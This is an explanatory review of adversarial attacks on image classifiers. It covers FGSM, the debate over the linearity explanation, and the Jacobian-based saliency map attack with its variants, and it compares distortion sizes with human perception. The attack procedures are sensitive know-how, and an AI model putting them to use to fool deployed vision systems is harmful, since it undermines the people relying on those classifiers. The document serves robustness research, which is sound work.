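Goodfellow and colleagues tested several kinds of classifier. A softmax classifier computes one weighted sum per class and has no hidden layers. In a maxout network, each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives a high output only for images close to a stored template. In this table, confidence is the average probability that the classifier gave to its wrong labels.

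| Classifier | Images | ε | Error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

In the 2013 experiments, slightly stronger random noise caused few mistakes, so the size of the distortion alone does not explain these errors. Before clipping, the RMS distortion of an FGSM image equals ε, which is 0.25 here.

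The changes to the digits are still large. An RMS distortion of 0.25 is about four times what the L-BFGS attack needed for networks with two hidden layers. The L2 size is 0.25 × 28 = 7, about two and a half times the distance between the closest 4 and 9 in MNIST.

The best-known FGSM image is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet misclassified after every pixel value moved by ε = 0.007. On the network's input scale, this is about one grey level, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. If the range from 0 to 255 is mapped to an interval of width W, one grey level becomes W/255, which is 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 0.0078 on a scale from −1 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues don't give GoogLeNet's input range, but 0.007 would match a width of about 1.8, or a width of 2 if they truncated 0.0078.

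The panda is a single picture, and the paper gives no error rate for GoogLeNet. Kurakin and colleagues reported error rates for another ImageNet network, Inception v3, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32 grey levels, compared with a little over 20% on clean images. So a change of two grey levels made this network wrong on most photographs, but roughly a third were still classified correctly even at 32.

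### Why every pixel moves by the full amount

An L∞ limit caps each pixel separately, so moving one pixel less doesn't allow another to move further. As long as the linear approximation holds, any pixel with a nonzero gradient increases the loss most by moving the full ε. In the example with gradient entries of 3, −0.2 and 0.01, the last pixel adds almost nothing to the loss, yet FGSM moves it as far as the first. Only a pixel with a gradient of exactly zero, or one stopped by clipping, moves less than ε.

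An L2 limit gives a different result, because the pixels then share one budget. The best step is proportional to the gradient itself:

η = ε·∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂

In *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) credit this version to Miyato and colleagues. In the example, the FGSM step before clipping has an L2 size of 0.173 and, by the linear approximation, raises the loss by 0.32. An L2 step of the same length would raise it by 0.52, moving the first pixel by 0.173 and the others hardly at all. FGSM is therefore an inefficient way to make a change with a small L2 size, even when its L∞ size is as small as possible.

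Large, uniform steps also usually survive when an image is saved, or printed and photographed. If ε is a whole number of grey levels, saving the image as an 8-bit file loses nothing. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked photographs, photographed the prints with a phone and ran the results through the network. At ε = 16, only 12.5% of the FGSM images that had fooled the network regained their correct label, compared with 72.2% for a repeated attack towards the least likely label, which makes finer changes. Each test started from 102 randomly chosen photographs.

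The pattern of equal steps may also be regular enough for a network to learn. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM images and found that it classified 87.0% of new FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, compared with 76.6% of clean photographs. They call this effect label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute its step, and they believe the network learned to recognise the step and recover the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that did not need the correct label.

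*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this account, because it also found the effect in attacks made without the correct label. It attributes the effect to one-step training, which bends the loss around each image so that a small step along the gradient's signs lowers the loss. If so, the attack would be changing the image in the wrong direction, and high accuracy on FGSM images would not show that the network had recognised anything in them.

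### Why a larger ε may not raise the error

Without clipping, a linear classifier's loss keeps rising along the FGSM direction, so a larger ε can only help the attack. The ImageNet results below look different. They are error rates for two normally trained networks, calculated from accuracies in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. The last column is for a single step towards the least likely label.

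| ε in grey levels | FGSM | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| 8 | 62.1% | 72.8% |
| 16 | 63.3% | 70.5% |

Making ε eight times larger added four percentage points to FGSM's error rate. The other attack did slightly worse at 16 grey levels than at 8.

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes a single step of size ε in the direction it gives. Suppose that after a step of t grey levels, the wrong label's logit minus the correct label's is −1 + t − 0.1t². The difference starts at −1, so the network classifies the original image correctly. At 2, 4 and 8 levels it is 0.6, 1.4 and 0.6, and the attack succeeds. At 16 it is −10.6, and the attack fails, although extrapolating from the initial gradient gives 15. An attacker who could stop anywhere up to 16 levels would have stopped earlier. As ε grows,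 FGSM starts to fool the network on some images and stops fooling it on others, so the total may barely change. Later attacks take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

At very large ε the error does rise. Kurakin and colleagues found in their other 2016 paper that accuracy stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and then fell to almost zero at 128, which is half the range from black to white. They point out that steps of this size also make the image unrecognisable to people. We can learn little about the network from an error on such an image, because the original label may no longer apply.

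### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too linearly. Before 2014, the usual guess was that they came from the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. Units that replace negative numbers with zero are linear on either side of zero, and designers tune networks with S-shaped units to stay mostly in the straight part of the curve. If this makes the whole network nearly linear, many tiny changes to the input will add up as they do in a weighted sum.

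Besides the attack's success, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" offers three kinds of support for its linear explanation. One is a plot of a maxout network's logits as a handwritten 4 is moved along its FGSM direction. The plot consists of straight pieces, and the wrong labels hold over a wide range of ε. This result does not fit the earlier idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets, but it covers only one digit and one network.

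If the linear account is right, attacks should also transfer between networks, because any sufficiently large change that points roughly along the gradient should work, and networks trained on the same task should have similar gradients. Kurakin and colleagues later found that, at ε = 16, between 47% and 59% of the FGSM images that fooled one of four ImageNet networks also fooled another. For the repeated attack towards the least likely label, the range was 9% to 15%. These rates include any mistakes the second network would also have made on the clean photographs.

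If networks resemble a common linear classifier, they should also make the same mistakes. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified a digit, they gave it the same label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity leaves some of the shared mistakes unexplained. Some agreement would occur anyway, because a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0.

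FGSM's success shows that the gradient at the original image often points towards a nearby wrong label. This can also be true of a strongly curved function, so the attack is weaker evidence for what Akhtar and Mian call the "linearity hypothesis" than they suggest when they write that FGSM substantiates it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one region to another. They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified, and to lines of the same length in random directions.

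The FGSM lines crossed many regions. In networks with ordinary training, they crossed more than the random lines did, with a median ratio of 1.36. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so about a quarter of the FGSM lines crossed no more regions than the random ones. Crossing regions need not matter if the slope stays about the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradients along each line with the gradient at the original image. The average difference was more than 250%, and they concluded that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false.

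That figure rules out a nearly constant gradient, but FGSM only needs the slope along its own line to stay roughly constant. Random changes in hundreds of gradient entries can cancel along that line. Suppose an image has 784 values, its gradient entries follow a bell curve, and the gradient further along the line differs from the first by a vector 2.5 times as long as the first, in a random direction. The slope along the FGSM line would then typically change by only about 11%. It would change much more if the differences pointed against the line, and an average over the whole gradient does not distinguish these cases. The flat ImageNet error rates are better evidence that the linear prediction fails, at least over distances of several grey levels.

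Other evidence for linearity is thin. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) defends the assumption with plots of a CIFAR-10 network's decision boundaries around randomly chosen images. The boundaries look almost straight, but each plot shows only two of 3,072 dimensions, and the loss can be nonlinear on either side of a straight boundary. *Case Study* (2017) found that the contributions of "a few" internal units in a network that detects eye disease grew in proportion to the size of a gradient step.

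Work on defences complicates the idea that networks are *too* linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the true loss can depart from its linear prediction within the attacker's limit:

γ(ε, x) = max |J(x + η) − J(x) − η·∇ₓJ(x)|, over all η with an L∞ size of at most ε

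On CIFAR-10 with ε at 8 grey levels, γ was around 10 for networks trained against attacks of one or two steps, and around 0.1 for those trained against four or more. The first group had learned a highly nonlinear loss surface, on which a short attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist nearby. Qin and colleagues then made networks more linear by penalising γ during training. One of these networks was 52.81% accurate on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, as good as the best earlier methods.

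Their reasoning also shows how a network can be both linear and resistant to attack. The loss can change by at most |η·∇ₓJ(x)| + γ, so a network is safe if it is nearly linear and its gradient is small. By the 2014 formula, an attacker can increase a linear function by at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is small whenever the gradient is small.

The role of the number of pixels is also disputed. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) reports that Tanay and Griffin challenged the linear explanation with two results. They built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples, and they showed that the problem does not get worse as the number of dimensions grows.

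A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose a classifier separates black images from white ones by checking whether the average pixel is above 0.5. Each weight is 1/n, so the largest change an attacker can make to the score is εmn = ε × (1/n) × n = ε. At ε = 0.25 this is too little to change any label, however many pixels the image has. The figure of 29.5 for a photograph is based on the assumption that the weights stay at 0.05 as n grows, whereas here they shrink. An attack's success depends on how large εmn is compared with the gap between the classes. It succeeds easily when a classifier puts much of its weight on pixels, or combinations of pixels, in which the classes hardly differ.

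Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by the angle between the decision boundary and the surface on which natural images lie. If the boundary runs close to that surface, a short step off the surface changes the label. Barati and colleagues also describe a proposal by Ilyas and colleagues, who trace adversarial examples to features of the training images that predict the label but that small changes can reverse. Removing those features from the training images made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate. Barati and colleagues propose their own theory of how learned functions converge on the correct one, but concede that it cannot explain why attacks transfer between different architectures.

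## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack: large changes to few pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels as much as possible and leaves the rest alone, whereas FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same small amount. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed JSMA to keep the L0 size small, although its L∞ size is usually 1. They expected an attack on few features to suit inputs that are harder to alter than images, such as malicious program files. The attack is targeted, and the attacker doesn't need the network's training data.

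### One derivative for each pixel and class

FGSM uses one number per pixel, the derivative of the loss. JSMA starts from the Jacobian, a table with an entry for every pixel and every class:

∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

Here Zⱼ is the score for class j and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. For an MNIST network, the table has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries.

Papernot and colleagues call this table the forward derivative, because they compute it from the first layer to the last. Let Hₖ be the output of layer k, Wₖ its weights, bₖ its constants and f its nonlinear function. The chain rule then gives

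∂Hₖ/∂xᵢ = f′(Wₖ·Hₖ₋₁ + bₖ) × (Wₖ·∂Hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ)

Back-propagation produces the same entries with one backward pass per class. The attack needs only the target class's derivatives and the sum of the other classes' derivatives, so two passes are enough, one for the target's score and one for the total of all the scores.

Papernot and colleagues trained a toy network to round two inputs and compute their logical AND. For inputs of 1 and 0.37, it outputs 0.11. For 1 and 0.43, it outputs 0.95, although 0.43 also rounds to 0 and the correct answer is still 0. The derivative of the output with respect to the second input has a sharp peak between these two points and is small wherever either input is near 0. An attacker can therefore use the derivatives to find where a small change to an input will change the output a lot.

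### The saliency map

For a target class t, the attacker wants pixels that raise the target's score and lower the scores of the other classes. Write

αᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ and βᵢ = the sum of ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than t

The saliency map gives each pixel a value:

S(i) = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0; otherwise S(i) = αᵢ × |βᵢ|

The first condition excludes pixels that would lower the target class's score when brightened, and the second excludes those that would raise the other classes' total score. A separate map for darkening pixels reverses both signs.

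Papernot and colleagues write that a high value marks a pixel that raises the target, lowers the other classes, "or both". But the value is the product of the two effects, so a pixel needs both to score well. A pixel with an effect of α = 10 on the target and β = −0.01 on the other classes gets a value of 0.1, while one with α = 1 and β = −1 gets 1. The map ranks the second pixel higher, although the first would raise the target ten times as much.

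### Why the attack changes pixels in pairs

Few single pixels meet both conditions. Papernot and colleagues give an example with two pixels, neither of which qualifies alone:

| | Target derivative | Sum for other classes | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | no, the others rise |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | no, the target falls |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | yes, with a value of 26.55 |

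The attack adds the derivatives of two pixels before it applies the conditions, so two pixels that each narrowly fail a condition can qualify together. Larger groups would qualify even more often, but there are many more of them to search. A 28×28 image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples.

### The loop on MNIST

The attacker sets two parameters. θ is the amount added to each chosen pixel, and Υ is the largest share of pixels that the attack may change, in per cent. The program then repeats these steps:

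1. Compute the derivatives of the class scores with respect to all 784 pixels.
2. For every pair of pixels still in the search, add up the two target derivatives to get α and the two sums for the other classes to get β.
3. Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, choose the one with the largest −α × β.
4. Add θ to both pixels. With θ = 1, both become fully white, whatever their value was before.
5. Remove both pixels from the search, since they can't go any higher.
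6. Run the network on the new image. Stop if it gives the target label, if the limit has been reached, or if no pixels remain.

Each round changes two pixels, so the number of rounds is at most 784 × Υ/200, rounded down. For Υ = 14.5%, the limit is 56 rounds, which can change 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image.

Papernot and colleagues chose θ = 1 because smaller or negative values made the attack change more pixels. This choice also affects storage, because a pixel at exactly 0 or 1 keeps its value when the image is saved as an 8-bit file. That fits the earlier finding that JSMA images survive rounding.

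However, derivatives describe the effect of small changes, and a step from black to white is the largest possible. The program recomputes the derivatives after changing each pair of pixels, which corrects later choices but not earlier ones. Papernot and colleagues describe the method as a best-first search without backtracking. A pixel that turns white in the first round stays white even if later rounds make that change unnecessary.

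So JSMA may not find the smallest set of pixels. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts by allowing every pixel to change, then rules out the least useful ones. With random target labels on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. JSMA's pixel counts, like the distances from L-BFGS, are upper limits on how much an attacker needs to change.

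Papernot and colleagues also ran the loop on a completely black image to check that the saliency map picks out meaningful pixels. They could recognise the resulting digit for the classes 0, 2, 3 and 5. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their stronger attacks, none of the digits was recognisable. The familiar shapes in the first test are therefore weak evidence of what an image needs to be classified as a 3, since the network also gives that label to images that look nothing like one.

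### Scores or probabilities?

Papernot and colleagues define the saliency map with the network's output probabilities, but in their experiments they take the derivatives of the logits instead. The logits are the outputs of what they call the last hidden layer, which has ten units, one for each digit. They left out the softmax step because it produces extreme derivatives and because they got better results without it.

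The derivative of the target's probability Fₜ shows where the extremes come from:

∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ = Fₜ × (∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − the sum of Fₖ·∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ over all classes k)

On a clean digit, their network gave the correct class a probability of about 0.99 and most other classes less than a millionth. Every derivative of such a small probability has the probability itself as a factor, and this factor grows enormously as the attack nears success.

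The factor Fₜ is the same for every pixel, however, so it doesn't affect which pixel ranks highest unless the numbers become too small for the computer to store. Probabilities also add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose, and β is always −α. The second sign condition is therefore met whenever the first is. Every pixel with a positive target derivative qualifies on its own, and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest derivatives. Logits have no fixed total, so Papernot and colleagues need both conditions and pairs of pixels.

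Later measurements only partly support their preference for logits. Carlini and Wagner tried both versions, as did Wiyatno and Xu (2018) in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*. The table gives the average number of changes in successful attacks without the limit Υ. "Easiest" means the attacker tried every wrong label and kept the one that needed the fewest changes.

| Study | Images | Target label | Logits | Probabilities |
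|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | easiest | 20 | 17 |
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | random | 56 | 45 |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | easiest | 20 | 25 |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | random | 58 | 110 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | MNIST | easiest | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | CIFAR-10 | easiest | 42.2 | 15.5 |

Papernot and colleagues made their choice for the MNIST image set, where probabilities gave the smaller change every time. The two studies disagree on CIFAR-10.

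Carlini and Wagner point out that the logit version treats a change in any class's score as equally important, even if that class has no chance of being predicted. This weakness may explain the version's poorer results. If brightening a pixel would raise the target's score by 10 but the least likely class's score by 15, the attack won't brighten it, although the increase for the least likely class would have no visible effect on the probabilities.

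### The main experiment

Papernot and colleagues first took one test digit from each class and tried to make the classifier read it as each of the other nine, with no limit on how many pixels they could change. All 90 attempts succeeded. The smallest change was 0.26% of the pixels, or two pixels, and the largest was 13.78%, or 108 pixels.

For the main experiment, they took 10,000 digits from each of MNIST's training, validation and test sets and attacked every digit once for each of the nine wrong labels, making 270,000 attempts, all with θ = 1 and Υ = 14.5%. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and success rates on the three sets differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. The average was 4.44% when failed attempts, which changed as many pixels as Υ allowed, were included. They had also tried higher limits,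 but these hardly raised the success rate.

If all 32 pixels went from black to white, the L2 size would be √32 ≈ 5.7 and the RMS distortion 0.20. This is a little less than FGSM's 0.25 on the same kind of image and more than three times the 0.058 that L-BFGS needed for a small network. The average of 4% therefore measures how much of the image changes, not how faint the change is. The paper's human study tested whether people could still name the digits, and its discussion mentions that differences between neighbouring pixels reveal the altered images.

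The darkening version, which sets pixels to black, did worse. It succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, changing an average of 3.62% of the pixels. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to classify the image at all. It may also do worse simply because most of a digit's image is already black, so this version can only change the strokes. The lower average doesn't show that this version is more efficient, because it leaves out the failed attempts, which probably include many that would have needed the largest changes.

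Wiyatno and Xu's results fit this reading. When they set no limit and kept only the easiest target, darkening succeeded on every MNIST digit and changed an average of 16.9 pixels, slightly fewer than the 17.9 for brightening.

The figure of 97.10% also depends on the network. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, ran JSMA with the same limit on another network of the same design. The attack succeeded in 87.34% of attempts on test digits, changing an average of 44.63 pixels. They attribute the lower success rate to their network's higher accuracy, which was 99.49% on test digits, against 99.41% for the original network, and 99.98% on training digits, against 98.93%. When they trained a second, less accurate network, JSMA's success rate rose to 96.7% on the first 1,000 test digits.

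Training on attacked digits also helped a little in two studies, though most attacks still worked. Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 attacked digits to the training set and attacked the new network 9,000 times. The success rate fell by 7.2%, and the attacks changed 37.5% more pixels on average. When Combey and colleagues added 20,000 JSMA images, the success rate fell from 87.34% to 77.94%, and the average number of changed pixels rose from about 45 to 54.

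### Which digits were hard

The 2.9% of attempts that failed were concentrated in certain digits. Papernot and colleagues found that 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Successful attacks also changed more pixels for pairs of digits with low success rates.

Part of this pattern is to be expected, because the attack can only add white to the image. A 1 is one thin stroke, so added white pixels can extend it towards almost any other digit, but they cannot remove the loop of a 0.

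Papernot and colleagues offer a different account. They tracked the class probabilities during the attacks and found that hard pairs needed more changes before the network stopped predicting the original label. After that, hard pairs needed about as many changes as easy ones to reach the target. They connect this with how confidently the network classifies some digits. Confidence may explain why some digits are hard to start from, but it doesn't explain why a given 0 is much harder to turn into a 1 than into an 8, since the network's initial confidence is the same in both cases.

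To compare pairs more precisely, they ran the attack at nine different limits, from 0.3% of the pixels to 38.3%, with 9,000 attempts at each. For an original digit s and a target t, each limit k gives a success rate τₖ and an average distortion εₖ. The hardness of the pair is the area under the curve of distortion against success rate:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε dτ ≈ the sum of (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × (εₖ₊₁ + εₖ)/2

Suppose three limits give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, with average distortions of 1%, 3% and 5%. The hardness is 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.4%. This is roughly the distortion that the attacker needs for each further gain in success, added up over all the gains.

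Attempts that never succeed add nothing to a pair's hardness. If a pair's success rate stayed at zero at every limit, there would be no gains to add up and its hardness would be 0, the same as for a pair that needs no effort. The high top limit of 38.3%, or 300 pixels, makes this less of a problem, but the success rate hardly rose once the limit passed 14.5%.

To help defenders identify vulnerable images before an attack, Papernot and colleagues propose the adversarial distance. It is 1 minus the share of pixels with a positive value in the first saliency map, so if 196 of 784 pixels have positive values, the distance is 0.75. In practice they counted pairs of pixels instead of single pixels. Averaged over 1,000 digits, the distances formed a pattern that resembled the hardness values, but they compared the two by eye and did not report a correlation coefficient. The distance also ignores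 how much each pixel would help the attack, so an image would look safe if only three pixels helped, even if their effect was very large.

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" defines a network's robustness as the smallest adversarial distance over a large set of images and target classes. It leaves open whether the average would be a better measure than the minimum.

### The cost of searching pairs

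An image with n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In every round, the program has to score every pair it has not already removed.

| Image | Values | Pairs per round |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 grey | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | 3,072 | about 4.7 million |
| Photograph, 224×224 colour | 150,528 | about 11.3 billion |
| Photograph, 299×299 colour | 268,203 | about 36 billion |

On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues produced each adversarial image in less than a second using a graphics processor. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 192 times as many values as an MNIST image, and about 37,000 times as many pairs of values. Storing one four-byte number for each pair would take 45 gigabytes. Changing 4% of the values, two at a time, would take about 3,000 rounds, compared with 16 for an MNIST image.

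Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why the method should do worse on larger networks. They were considering the network's architecture, but the obstacle turned out to be the size of the image. Carlini and Wagner made an existing implementation 50 times faster and still could not run it on ImageNet photographs. They estimated that each round would take 2³⁶ operations, about 69 billion, which matches the last row of the table if each pair counts twice. When they dropped the pair search, success fell sharply, so they recorded JSMA as failing on every photograph. Their own L0 attack succeeded on all of them, changing an average of 410 pixels for a random target, less than half a per cent of the image.

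Later surveys, including the one by Wiyatno and colleagues, repeated the claim that JSMA requires too much computation for ImageNet. The claim is sound for the logit version, but in the version that uses probabilities, the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest target derivatives, which a program can find in one pass through the list. Carlini and Wagner list both versions as failing. It is uncertain whether the probability version would work on photographs with this shortcut, because with 1,000 classes the target's probability may start so low that its derivatives round to zero.

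A faster search also exists for logits. Norton and Qi (2017), in *Adversarial-Playground*, needed quick responses for a web page that demonstrates attacks, so they considered only pairs in which one pixel ranks near the top by its target derivative. With the top 15% of pixels and Υ = 15%, their version succeeded on 81.6% of MNIST test digits in 0.47 seconds each, compared with 82.4% in 0.75 seconds for the full search. With the top 30%, it succeeded on 84.4%, slightly more than the full search, so the best-scoring pair in one round is evidently not always the best choice for the attack as a whole.

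Norton and Qi describe the number of top-ranked pixels as a small constant, which would make the computation grow in proportion to the size of the image. In their tests, however, the number is a fixed share of the pixels, so the computation still grows with the square of the image's size. For a 224×224 photograph, a 15% share would leave more than three billion pairs to check in every round.

### Variants without a target or a fixed direction

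Wiyatno and Xu removed two choices that the original attack leaves to the attacker: the target class and whether to brighten or darken pixels. Their non-targeted version looks for pixel pairs that lower the score of the correct class and raise the total score of the others, and it stops at any wrong label. Their maximal version considers every class as a possible target and both directions of change. In each round it picks the pair with the highest value across all these options, then brightens or darkens the two pixels according to the signs of the derivatives. It keeps a record of past changes so that it doesn't repeatedly brighten and darken the same pixel.

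They tested the variants on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table shows the average number of changes for attacks on probabilities with θ = 1. Every attack in the table succeeded on all images.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest target, brightening | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Easiest target, darkening | 16.9 | 32.3 | 19.3 |
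| No target, brightening | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| No target, darkening | 17.8 | 34.2 | 23.5 |
| Maximal | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

Wiyatno and Xu conclude that the maximal version compares well throughout. It needs the fewest changes only on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it needs more than the original attack with brightening. However, the original attack has to be run nine times on each image to find the easiest target, while the other variants run once. The maximal version's flexibility requires more computation in each round, because it scores every pair once for each class.

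They also tried smaller steps, with θ set to 0.1 and no pixel allowed to change by more than 0.5. On MNIST, the maximal attack then changed an average of 31.5 pixels instead of 14.9, but the average L2 size of the change fell from 3.04 to 1.71. On CIFAR-10, the number of changed pixels rose from 17.4 to 23.3 and the L2 size fell from 2.16 to 0.54. The success rate stayed above 98% on both datasets. An attacker who cares more about making the change faint than about changing few pixels is therefore better off with smaller steps than with the full step that Papernot and colleagues recommend.

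### Variants that weight the classes

In the logit version, classes with almost no probability can influence the choice of pixels, a weakness that Combey and colleagues fixed. Suppose the network gives the current label a probability of 0.9, the target 0.1 and a third class almost nothing. Brightening a certain pixel raises the current label's score by 3 and the target's by 1, and lowers the third class's by 10. Under the original rule, α = 1 and β = 3 − 10 = −7, so the pixel qualifies with a value of 7. But brightening it lowers the target's probability, because the current label's score rises more than the target's.

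Their weighted version multiplies each class's derivative by its probability before adding up the others. In the example, β becomes 0.9 × 3 − 0 × 10 = 2.7, which is positive, so the rule rejects the pixel. The weights come from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability:

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ)·∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − the sum of Fₖ·∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ over the classes k other than t

If the target's derivative is positive and the weighted sum is negative, the whole expression is positive, so the target's probability must rise, at least for a small step.

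A second version, the Taylor JSMA, also multiplies each derivative by how far the pixel can still change. Brightening a pixel at 0.9 with a derivative of 2 adds at most 0.2 to the score, while brightening a black pixel with a derivative of 1 can add 1. The original rule ranks the first pixel higher if the two are otherwise equal.

Combey and colleagues compared the three on test images that their networks classified correctly, and allowed at most 112 changes per image.

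| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST changes | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

Most of the gain comes from the weights. Both variants also ran faster, by factors of 1.28 and 1.41 on MNIST, because they needed fewer rounds.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack still made smaller changes, averaging about 25 on a sample of CIFAR-10 images, but Combey and colleagues needed an hour and a half to make nine images with it and 100 seconds with their own attacks. Carlini and Wagner had reported that their attack was only two to ten times slower than their optimised JSMA, so much of the difference in speed probably comes from the code. The new variants still search over pairs, and Combey and colleagues accept that these variants are no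 more practical for large images than the original.

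## What people can see: the evidence behind "imperceptible"

To check whether the changes made by L-BFGS, FGSM and JSMA are imperceptible, we need their sizes in the same units and evidence of what people notice at those sizes.

### The three attacks in the same units

On MNIST, the L2 size is 28 times the RMS distortion. The figures for JSMA and FGSM in this table are upper limits.

| Attack | Network | Result | L2 size | RMS, grey levels | Largest change to a pixel, grey levels |
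|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Two hidden layers of 100 | every training digit misclassified | 1.6 | 15 | not given |
| L-BFGS | Two hidden layers of 200 | every training digit misclassified | 1.8 | 17 | not given |
| JSMA, 32 pixels | Convolutional | chosen label in 97.1% of attempts | 5.7 | 52 | 255 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | Maxout | wrong label on 89.4% of test digits | 7.0 | 64 | 64 |

The FGSM limit ignores clipping, which leaves a black pixel unchanged when the attack would darken it. If four-fifths of a digit image's pixels are black and half of those have a negative gradient sign, 40% of the image's pixels don't change, and the L2 size drops from 7.0 to 5.4. The JSMA limit assumes that all 32 changed pixels start out black.

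The table gives the size of the changes in the images a viewer would see. It doesn't rank the attacks by efficiency, because the networks and the goals differ. L-BFGS is designed to keep the L2 size of the change small, and JSMA to keep the number of changed pixels small. FGSM applies the same ε to every digit, including digits that the network would have misclassified with a smaller ε.

Distances between real digits give a scale for judging the size of the attacks' changes. Goodfellow's list of the closest MNIST pairs from different classes includes a 7 and a 9 with an L2 distance of 3.21, and a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels, with an L2 distance of 4.86. The L-BFGS changes are smaller than both distances, while the limits for JSMA and FGSM are larger than both. JSMA's cap of 112 pixels also exceeds the 63 that separate the 3 from the 7. An attacker allowed to change 112 pixels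 could therefore turn one real digit into another, so the cap by itself can't guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

Individual pixel values changed far less in photographs than in the digit images. L-BFGS needed an average RMS distortion of about 1.7 grey levels to fool AlexNet, assuming the reported figure uses pixel values from 0 to 1, and FGSM changed the panda image by about one grey level. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 1.7 grey levels gives an L2 size of 2.5. This is larger than the 1.6 for the digits, even though the typical change to each value is about nine times smaller. There is no JSMA figure for photographs because its search over pairs of pixels was too slow for them.

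The strongest claims of invisibility also concern photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues sum up the 2013 results by writing that on "some datasets, such as ImageNet" the differences were "indistinguishable to the human eye". For their own MNIST images, they claim only that people can read the digits. Szegedy and colleagues are less careful and call their adversarial examples "visually hard to distinguish" for every network they studied, including the MNIST networks.

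### What the first two papers offered as evidence

Szegedy and colleagues printed one figure of photographs that AlexNet classified as ostriches, and another of cars that a classifier built on a network trained with YouTube images did not recognise as cars. They state that they chose the AlexNet examples "strictly randomly", with no selection afterwards, and they put full-resolution versions online. A third figure shows a random subset of altered digits next to the originals.

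Choosing the images at random prevents a flattering selection, but it doesn't measure how visible the changes are, because nobody recorded what viewers noticed. Readers of the paper can only judge from small reproductions, and they know which image was altered.

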